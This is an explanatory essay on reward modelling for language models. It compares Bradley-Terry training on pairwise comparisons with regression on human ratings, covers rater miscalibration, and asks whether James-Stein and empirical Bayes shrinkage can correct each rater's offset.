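# Whether shrinkage estimators can recover, from people's ratings of AI responses, the magnitude that Bradley-Terry reward models discard

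## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A reward model gives each response from an AI system a numerical score for how good it is. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train a language model, which requires judging far more responses than people could read. Human raters can either give a single response a rating, such as 4 out of 5, or compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

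A comparison shows which response a person preferred, but not by how much. Ratings are numerical, but people use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 2. Shrinkage estimators are statistical methods that move separate noisy estimates part of the way towards a common value to lower their total error. Whether they could recover from ratings how much better one response is than another depends on how a reward model uses ratings and comparisons, and on what distorts the ratings.

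### From human judgements to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step pipeline that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. First, forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the newest model's outputs.

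Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, writes the goal of that last step as

$$J=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the language model writes. The second measures how far its outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the weight of that distance. An average depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order, which is why some researchers believe that training needs magnitudes. Rejection sampling, a simpler procedure, uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. The language model writes ten to thirty or more responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring one.

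Developers now use reward models alongside other kinds of reward. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), has eight stages and uses a reward model only in the last. Tests and answer keys can check code and mathematics, but they can't check the quality of an open-ended answer, and a learned reward is also easier for the language model to exploit. Reflection released its first open-weight model in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The developers map these levels onto a scale from 0 to 1.

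Reflection still treats human judgement as the standard. Every two weeks, its raters score new responses to 200 to 300 prompts on nine attributes, such as correctness and tone, using a five-point scale. They also compare each response with a reference. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps the ratings separate. Some developers could therefore use ratings they already have.

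### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers response 1 as

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

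*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains the element of chance in the choice by differences between raters, and derives the Bradley-Terry formula from them. Each rater sees the true value of a response plus a personal bias, and picks the response for which the sum is higher. If the difference between a rater's two biases has a standard logistic distribution across raters, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it has a normal distribution, the result is the slightly different curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The logistic shape is therefore an assumption about raters, and Lambert calls the model a useful approximation.

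To fit a reward model, developers take a language model and add a layer that outputs one number once it has read the whole response. They then look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the logarithm of the probability and flipping its sign gives the loss for one comparison, where $r_w$ is the reward of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser:

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

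The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry loss does not include how much better the winner was. A pair in which one response is slightly clearer is recorded the same way as a pair in which one response is right and the other dangerously wrong. Magnitude can be recovered only from choice frequencies, since under the model a response wins more often when the gap is larger. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a body of proofs that fitting the model recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model.

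The rewards also lack a fixed zero. Adding 10 to both $r_1$ and $r_2$ changes no probability, and because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. Chang and colleagues used one Bradley-Terry reward model to score three public datasets of comparisons. The preferred responses had average rewards of 17.06, 9.60 and −4.23, and the team warns against ranking the datasets by these averages.

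How much this matters depends on the training method. The Amazon and Reflection teams both use GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect. It can have an effect in a variant of rejection sampling that Lambert describes, where developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. In his example, with five prompts and four responses to each, this method keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. With Bradley-Terry rewards, that selection might reflect only where each prompt's arbitrary zero point happens to fall.

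### Fitting a reward model to ratings

The alternative is ordinary regression. If rater $j$ gives response $i$ the rating $y_{ij}$, the squared-error loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}=(r_i-y_{ij})^2.$$

When a response has several ratings, the loss is smallest at their mean, so if one person rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, training pulls the model's reward for it towards 3. This reward has the same zero and unit as the rating scale.

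HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is a standard example. About 1,000 raters scored 21,362 responses, two to each prompt, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. The reward model outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues combined three of them into a single reward (0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence), then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. They chose the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in a benchmark, so even with ratings, a test of ranking helped to set the final scale.

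Wang and colleagues argue that when a reward model is trained on ratings, a response it scores 4 is better than one it scores 2, even if the responses answer different prompts. This is true only to the extent that the people who rated different prompts meant the same thing by a 4, and in HelpSteer2 the raters seldom had responses in common.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error of single scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences. The bound holds because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4. If each of two scores is within 0.4 of the truth, their difference is off by at most 0.8, and the predicted probability by at most 0.2. But the proof measures error against a response's true score, so a reward model could match its training ratings perfectly and still be far from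 the truth if those ratings are inaccurate.

Ratings can also miss differences that comparisons catch, because a five-point scale has too few steps to record every difference people notice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which contains comparisons of the same pairs of responses that HelpSteer2's raters had scored. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference, but raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

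### How ratings go wrong

The notation from here on comes from a paper on peer review, Wang and Shah's *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018). They suppose that each item $i$ has a true value $x_i$ and that reviewer $j$ reports the score $f_j(x_i)$. For AI responses, $x_i$ is the quality of response $i$, and the calibration function $f_j$ describes how rater $j$ turns quality into a score. Wang and Shah assume nothing about the shape of $f_j$ except that it always rises with quality. Real ratings also contain noise. A rater may give the same response a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow without any change in standards.

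The notation assumes that quality is one number. Lambert objects that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to a single score. Reflection's data somewhat support this simplification, since one factor dominated the ratings of its nine attributes and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference.

Raters are miscalibrated when their calibration functions differ, so that the same score means different things from different raters. Some forms of miscalibration do more damage than others. Suppose three responses have qualities of 2, 4 and 8, so that the step from the second to the third is twice the step from the first to the second.

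| How the rater scores | Quality 2 | Quality 4 | Quality 8 | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: quality plus 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Order and gaps |
| Slope: half the quality, plus 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Order and ratio of gaps |
| Curve: quality squared, divided by 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | Order only |
| Drift: 3 points stricter after the first response | 2 | 1 | 5 | Not even the order |
| Length: quality plus 1 point per 100 words (responses of 400, 100 and 100 words) | 6 | 5 | 9 | Not even the order |

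Each rater's offset $b_j$ and positive slope $a_j$ together make a linear distortion, $f_j(x)=a_jx+b_j$. A curved scale is still a monotone distortion, because better responses still get higher scores, but it changes the ratio of the two gaps from 1:2 to 1:4.

The table covers one rater at a time. When scores come from different raters, even a constant offset can reverse the order of two responses. If a lenient rater who adds 3 points scores the response of quality 2, and an accurate rater scores the response of quality 4, the worse response gets a 5 and the better one a 4. Wang and Shah describe a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores all lie between 0 and 0.4, so any paper the lenient reviewer reads gets a higher score than any paper the strict one reads. In another of their examples, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to an extreme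 reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9, so the same improvement adds 0.1 to one reviewer's score and 0.8 to the other's.

Comparisons avoid these distortions as long as one rater judges both responses with the same calibration function. If $f_j$ rises with quality, whatever its shape, then $f_j(x_1)>f_j(x_2)$ exactly when $x_1>x_2$. HelpSteer2 gained part of this advantage for ratings by having each rater score the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

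Drift is a change over time in one rater's calibration function. Lambert notes that preferences shift during and after labelling, and Reflection's fortnightly data show something close to drift. Raters' overall judgement at first depended most on how fully a response covered the request, but over time focus came to matter more and coverage less. Each batch came from a newer and stronger model, though, so raters may have begun to notice the faults that remained. Either way, a reward model fitted to the early batches would have misjudged the later ones.

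Scores that depend on something other than quality are harder still, because no function of $x_i$ alone can describe them. Length is the familiar example, and comparisons don't remove its effect, since a rater who likes long answers will also favor them in pairs. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on comparisons alone may treat length as quality, and they consider separate verbosity ratings a remedy. The Amazon and Reflection teams both subtract a length penalty from the reward during training, and Reflection reports that its reward model scored longer responses higher.

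### Better order and recovered magnitude

People who debate ratings often conflate two questions. The first is whether scores help order responses correctly, beyond what comparisons or rankings alone allow. The second is whether scores measure how much better one response is than another. The discussion below considers both, because answering one does not settle the other.

Suppose a method estimates the qualities of the three responses in the table as 1, 2 and 3. The order is correct, but the two gaps between the estimates are equal when one is really twice the other. The opposite error can happen just as easily. If two responses have qualities 5.0 and 5.1 and a method estimates them as 5.1 and 5.0, each estimate is nearly right but the order is wrong.

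Magnitude also needs a definition, since quality has no natural zero or unit. An estimate can be right or wrong only about the ratios of gaps in quality, such as whether the improvement from one response to a second is half, or a tenth, of the improvement from the second to a third. Applying the same linear distortion to every rating preserves these ratios, but a curved scale changes them.

The literature focuses more on order than on magnitude. In their main results, Wang and Shah count an estimated ranking as wrong if any part of it is wrong, so their theorems cover order but not the size of the gaps between items. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model needs only to preserve order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same response the highest score. This clearly holds when developers keep the best of several responses, but less clearly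 when they maximise average reward.

Pair accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, also depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher, so a model that scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 has the same pair accuracy as one that scores them 2, 4 and 8. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends also checking whether the predicted probabilities match people's choices and how the language model behaves after training. Both checks can reveal errors in the gaps between scores that pair accuracy can't detect.

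## The case for using only which response was preferred

Because raters use scales so differently, many researchers would keep only the order of their scores. On this ordinal view, developers should ask raters which of two responses is better, or convert each rater's scores into a ranking. Supporters argue that different people's scores are not comparable, and that people compare responses more reliably than they rate them. They can also argue that developers lose little information about magnitude this way, because they can use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the size of a difference from how often people choose each response.

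### Scores that are not comparable

Suppose a rater gives three responses a 3, a 4 and a 5. If the rater uses the scale evenly, the two steps in quality are equal. If the rater reserves a 5 for exceptional answers, the step from 4 to 5 is larger. A developer cannot tell from the scores how the rater used the scale, and so can trust only the order of the scores.

Combining different raters' scores makes this worse. Wang and Shah quote a 2003 paper in which Yoav Freund and colleagues recommended rankings because viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences".

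Wang and Shah give two reasons why estimating each rater's scale and undoing it often fails. The usual corrections give each rater an offset, or an offset and a slope, but people's real distortions are more complicated. Many raters also judge too few items for anyone to estimate even one or two numbers about them. In many tests of web designs, for example, each person sees a single design, so a high score may come from a good design or a lenient person. John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." His remark covers only one conference, and Wang and Shah give no figures for it. It is evidence that a correction can do more harm than good, but a more cautious one might still help.

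Keeping only the order also means discarding some ratings. A rater who judges only one response gives no order, so that rating is worthless on the ordinal view. (Wang and Shah's theorem, which a later section covers, contradicts this.) In a dataset such as HelpSteer2, where each rater scored both responses to a prompt, a rater's two scores give an order unless they are equal.

### Whether people compare better than they rate

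In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write that most published findings favour comparisons, and that the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah. The most direct evidence they cite is an experiment.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers for each. They randomly assigned each worker either to compare pairs of items or to give every item a number. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, on tag-lines and search results, had no right answers, so the error for those is how often workers disagreed with each other.

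| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
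| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

If people compared two items by scoring each one and subtracting, their comparisons could not be more accurate than the order of their scores. Comparisons were more accurate in six of the seven tasks, so people seem to judge pairs differently. Scoring also took workers 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing. But the accuracy advantage was large only for circles and piano notes, which few people are used to describing in numbers. The tasks most like judging an AI response are probably the tag-lines, where comparisons were 2 points less accurate than scores, and the search results, where they were 4 points more accurate.

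Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks, and measured errors in both order and magnitude. Comparisons gave a better order than scores in all three. The squared error in magnitude was about half as large with comparisons as with scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), somewhat smaller for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons can therefore recover magnitude at least as well as raw scores. However, Shah and colleagues analysed the scores as if all workers used the same scale, so the experiment did not test scores corrected for each rater.

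It may seem strange that a choice between two options can compete with a number. With $d$ items and $n$ judgements spread evenly over them, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected squared error is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for scores},\qquad C\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for comparisons},$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma$ are the noise in a single score and a single comparison. Both errors shrink at the same rate, so which method is better depends on the noise and on $C$, however many judgements developers collect. The value of $C$ depends on how far apart the items can be, and if there is no limit on that distance, the worst-case error for comparisons is infinite.

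Fageot and colleagues also cite a survey with no measurements of its own, *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023). *Bridging the Gap* says that rankings tend to be easier to collect, that reducing a text to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and that scores may not separate texts of similar quality. It adds that people who see one text alone may not think of better alternatives, and so may score it too highly.

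*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) provides the theoretical evidence. In its model, everyone agrees on the order of $n$ items, and each user likes every item above a personal threshold, which the researchers do not know. Two items get different ratings only from a user whose threshold falls between them. A nearly perfect ranking therefore requires on the order of $n^2$ users, whereas $n\log n$ comparisons are enough. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, that is a million users compared with about 10,000 comparisons.

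This proof assumes that ratings have only two levels and that people never make mistakes. These assumptions favour comparisons, because a user who never makes mistakes can order any pair, however close. The proof also complicates the argument about incomparable scores. Differences between users make individual scores hard to compare, but they also allow coarse ratings to combine into a fine ranking. If every user had the same threshold, ratings could only sort the items into two groups.

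Comparisons of AI responses are much less reliable than this model assumes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7 and also to compare them, with ties allowed. One person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half an agreement.

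The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. This includes pairs with equal ratings where people picked a winner in the comparison. Such pairs were probably common, since about 80% of responses had ratings above 4. But people also seem to have applied different standards to the two tasks. In some pairs, they rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two.

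Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the chosen responses with reference responses, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the model trained on ratings. Part of the apparent advantage of training on comparisons may therefore come from also using comparisons to evaluate the models.

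Comparisons may not be easier than ratings either. Fageot and colleagues point out that comparing long texts or videos is demanding because people must keep both in mind. Most items in Shah and colleagues' experiment were short. Wang and Shah accept that comparisons are often easier and faster in quick online tasks, but argue that the difference disappears when people spend substantial time on each judgement, as in peer review. Raters of long AI responses could be working quickly or spending that much time.

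Even if comparisons are more reliable, ratings may be worth keeping. In simulations with 100 items, Fageot and colleagues assumed that a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating and that accuracy mattered most for the best items. They used ratings to pick out promising items, then comparisons to rank them. In one simulation with a large budget, this mix reached a weighted correlation of over 0.9 with the true scores, against about 0.6 for either method alone. But they chose the eightfold ratio without measuring it. When a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget and all items counted equally, comparisons alone did slightly better than the mix.

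### How choice frequencies show magnitude

The Bradley-Terry model does not discard all magnitude. If response 1 wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with response 2, solving the model's formula for the gap in reward gives

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Winning 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, and winning 95% implies a gap of 2.94. These gaps are additive, so if one response beats a second 73% of the time, and the second beats a third 73% of the time, the model predicts that the first will beat the third 88% of the time.

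Suppose the three responses from the previous section, with qualities of 2, 4 and 8, have rewards of 0.5, 1 and 2. People will then choose the second over the first in 62% of comparisons, and the third over the second in 73%. A developer can calculate from these percentages alone that the reward gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the second gap is twice the first.

The model still doesn't use the strength of preference that each rater could have reported. If 73 out of 100 raters choose a response, the reward gap is 1 whether they found it slightly better or much better.

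Choice frequencies reveal magnitude only because people disagree or make mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, raters' personal biases outweigh a small gap in value more often than a large one, so the share of raters who choose the worse response shows how large the gap is. Without biases or mistakes, the better response would win every time and the frequencies would reveal only the order. The arguments for comparisons are therefore in tension, because developers can recover less magnitude when people's choices are more consistent.

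### What this inference assumes

Converting win rates into gaps requires assuming a shape for the noise. The table below compares logistic noise with the normal noise in Thurstone's model, both scaled so that a 73% win rate means a gap of 1.

| Win rate | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
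| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for close pairs, but at a 99.9% preference rate the logistic gap is more than a third larger. Evidence on what people are willing to pay, covered in a later section, counts against the logistic shape.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve's shape from the data instead of choosing it in advance. The method first estimates each player's strength using the logistic curve. It then replaces that curve with the non-decreasing curve that best fits the observed win rates, re-estimates the strengths, and repeats. Yamasaki found that this could improve predictions and rankings on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results, but did not test it on reward models.

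Relaxing the curve also makes magnitude harder to recover. If developers know only that the curve rises, they can infer from win rates of 62% and 73% that the second gap is larger than the first, but not that it is twice as large. They could narrow down the ratio by comparing many responses of intermediate quality, because equal win rates would still mean equal gaps. This would take far more data. Yamasaki's fitted curve can also have flat stretches, where different gaps give the same predicted win rate, so Yamasaki recommends ranking players by total predicted win rates instead of estimated strengths.

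Frequencies also require repeated comparisons, which reward-model datasets rarely contain. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from competing models. One arena collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A response in a typical reward-model dataset appears in only one comparison, so its win rate is 0% or 100%, and the formula above gives an infinite gap.

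Reward models get around this by pooling. They predict rewards from features of the text, so comparisons of many similar responses can take the place of repeated comparisons of one pair. The published version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves that the estimated gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward is smooth enough and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

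Sun and colleagues' error bound becomes much looser as choices become nearly unanimous. Mistaking a 50% win rate for 51% changes the implied reward gap by only 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. They therefore suggest comparing responses with similar rewards.

However, raters make more mistakes on pairs that are close in quality. In an example where qualities follow a normal distribution, Sun and colleagues calculate that doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct choices from 67.5% to 77.8%. They propose comparing responses to different prompts, which can increase the average gap in quality. This might also give the rewards a common zero across prompts, which Bradley-Terry rewards usually lack. But larger gaps make the magnitude harder to measure, so developers may need different pairs for learning the order and for measuring the magnitude.

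Pooling also assumes that raters are equally consistent on every topic. How often raters choose the better response depends on the gap in quality divided by the noise in their judgments, so a gap of 2 produces an 88% win rate if the noise is 1, but only 73% if the noise is 2. If raters are twice as noisy about poetry as about arithmetic, a Bradley-Terry model will give an improvement in a poem half the reward of an equal improvement in a calculation.

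A more basic problem is that raters can agree almost unanimously when little is at stake. If two responses are identical except for a typo, 99 out of 100 raters might prefer the one without it, which implies a reward gap of 4.6. In another pair, one response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but many raters might miss the error and only 60 out of 100 choose the safe response, which implies a gap of 0.4. The reward model would then penalize the typo more than eleven times as much as the dangerous dose.

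Collecting more comparisons from the same kinds of raters would not fix this. The frequencies accurately measure how many people prefer each response, but a trivial difference can produce more agreement than a serious one. Ratings could help if the raters who notice the overdose give that response a very low score.

### When order is enough

Supporters of the ordinal view can reply that reward models do not need magnitude. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two responses with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, its estimates $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ satisfy

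$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0.$$

Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough both for picking the best of several responses and for contextual bandits, problems where a system picks one action in each situation and receives a reward for it.

Developers would not need the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the reward. That output reflects the response's chance of beating a random rival, so it depends on which rivals are in the data.

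Learning the right order from noisy comparisons is still difficult. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with raters' choices will order responses correctly most of the time. With one choice of the proof's parameters, a model that matches 99.75% of raters' choices is guaranteed to order 75% of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which raters themselves are right less than about 97% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people matched each other's comparisons only 62.7% of the time, so no reward model could reach 99.75% on similar judgements.

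Order is also not enough for the objective $J$ in the previous section, which balances average reward against distance from the starting language model. For two responses to the same prompt, the best solution multiplies the starting odds of the first against the second by

$$e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

If β is 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. Two reward models that agree on the order of every pair can therefore produce language models that behave quite differently.

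A reward model can put every pair of responses in the right order and still be wrong about which language model is better on average. Suppose one language model always writes responses of quality 4, while another writes responses of quality 2 half the time and quality 8 the other half. The second has the higher average quality, 5 against 4. A reward model that scores qualities 2, 4 and 8 as 1, 3 and 4 orders every pair correctly, but it gives the first language model an average score of 3 and the second an average of 2.5.

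## The case for correcting each rater partway towards the average

If the order of responses is not enough, developers might try to undo each rater's offset and slope in the ratings they already collect. Wang and Shah objected that many raters judge too few items for this. Supporters of shrinkage reply that developers can correct each rater partway, almost fully for a rater with many ratings and only slightly for one with few. Their case starts from a theorem about estimating several quantities at once.

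### Stein's result

Suppose a researcher measures $N$ quantities once each. Each measurement $z_i$ is the true value $\mu_i$ plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that no estimator has a lower expected total squared error than this for all true values when $N$ is one or two, but that some do when $N$ is three or more.

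Five years later, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for such an estimator:

$$\hat\mu_i=\left(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\right)z_i,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2.$$

Every measurement moves towards zero by the same proportion. If the measurements are 3, 1 and −2, then $S$ is 14, the multiplier is 0.93, and the estimates are 2.79, 0.93 and −1.86.

The unshrunk measurements have an expected total squared error of $N$. For the James-Stein estimator it is

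$$N-(N-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right].$$

If all the true values are zero and each measurement has variance 1, the James-Stein estimator's total expected squared error is 2, even with a hundred quantities. Its advantage over the raw measurements gets smaller as the true values move away from zero, but never disappears.

Shrinkage works because noise spreads measurements out. On average, $z_i^2$ is $\mu_i^2+1$, so $S$ exceeds the sum of the squared true values by $N$. Each measurement is unbiased, but together they lie too far from zero, and shrinking them removes some of the excess.

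Brown and Zhao (2012), in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, explain why this takes at least three quantities. They treat the measurements as a single point in $N$-dimensional space. Noise in the $N-1$ directions at right angles to the true point always pushes the measured point further out, and shrinking counteracts it. Noise along the line to the true point can push the measured point either way, and this uncertainty uses up part of the gain. If the multiplier is $1-C/S$ for some constant $C$, the expected reduction in total error is

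$$\left[2C(N-2)-C^2\right]\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right].$$

With two quantities, the bracket is $-C^2$, so any shrinkage of this kind does harm. With three, the bracket is positive for every $C$ between 0 and 2 and is largest at $C = 1$, the value in the James-Stein formula.

The proof does not require the quantities to be related. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss a well-known example that combines the batting averages of 18 baseball players with the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago. Shrinking all 19 numbers together still lowers the expected total error. They add that the improvement is minor when the true values are far apart and larger when they are close. Shrinkage can therefore be applied to raters who have little in common without raising the expected total error, but it helps much more if most raters use the scale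 in similar ways.

### Lower total error with some worse estimates

The theorem guarantees a lower sum of errors, but individual estimates can get worse. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* contains a simulation with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. Estimates of the first nine quantities all improved, but the average squared error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

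The chapter also uses the first 45 at-bats of the 18 players to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. Shrinking each player's early average towards the group average cut the total squared error to 28% of what it was without shrinkage. Roberto Clemente started at .400, and shrinkage lowered his estimate to .294. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so shrinkage replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size.

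One remedy is to limit how far any estimate can move. If the limit is one standard deviation of the noise, Clemente's estimate becomes .334, and the method loses only about 10% of its overall advantage. As another remedy, Stein suggested dividing a very large set of quantities into groups and shrinking each group separately. He had calculated that when one quantity is far from zero and all the others are at zero, the error in that one can equal the error in all the others combined.

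Developers could use either remedy for raters. Without one of them, a rater who really is unusually strict looks partly like an ordinary rater who was measured badly.

### Estimating how far to shrink

James and Stein's formula shrinks towards zero by an amount that seems to come from nowhere. A Bayesian argument explains it. Suppose raters' true offsets follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $t^2$, and the measured offset $z_j$ of rater $j$ has sampling variance $V$, meaning the variance that comes from having only a limited number of ratings. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

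$$\hat b_j=m+w\,(z_j-m),\qquad w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+V}.$$

If raters differ a lot and the measurements are precise, $w$ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the rater's own data. If raters hardly differ or the measurements are imprecise, $w$ is close to 0 and every rater gets nearly the average offset. When $t^2$ equals $V$, each rater's estimate moves halfway to the average.

A Bayesian would need to know $m$ and $t^2$ in advance. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins showed that someone who faces the same estimation problem many times can often learn what they need from the data. One of his examples uses counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as the number of accidents each driver has in a year. The estimated underlying rate for a driver with $x$ accidents is $x+1$ times the number of drivers with $x+1$ accidents, divided by the number with $x$. If 100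 drivers had one accident and 30 had two, the estimate for a driver with one accident is 2 × 30/100, or 0.6. The estimate is below 1 because the other drivers' records show that many of those with one accident were unlucky.

Efron and Morris, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, reviewed the James-Stein estimator in the same terms. With $V=1$ and a mean of zero, the correct fraction to remove from each measurement is $1/(t^2+1)$, and $(N-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of it. With ten quantities and $t^2=V$, using this estimate makes the expected error 20% higher than it would be if $t^2$ were known, but the excess is inversely proportional to the number of quantities. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, describes the general approach as borrowing strength from the ensemble.

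Take five raters whose measured offsets are +12, +5, 0, −4 and −13 points on a 100-point scale, each with a sampling variance of 25. Their mean is 0, and their squares add up to 354. Because the mean is itself an estimate, the formula uses $N-3$ in place of $N-2$, and the theorem now requires at least four quantities. The multiplier is

$$1-\frac{(5-3)\times 25}{354}=0.86.$$

Another common approach estimates $t^2$ directly. The variance of the five measured offsets is 354/4, or 88.5. Sampling noise accounts for 25 of this, which leaves 63.5 for real differences between raters, so $w$ is 63.5/88.5, or 0.72.

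| Measured offset | James-Stein estimate (× 0.86) | Estimate from $t^2$ (× 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| +12 | +10.3 | +8.6 |
| +5 | +4.3 | +3.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| −13 | −11.2 | −9.3 |

The two multipliers differ noticeably because five raters give a poor estimate of how much raters vary. With a thousand raters, the multipliers would be almost identical.

### Shrinking comparisons and training baselines

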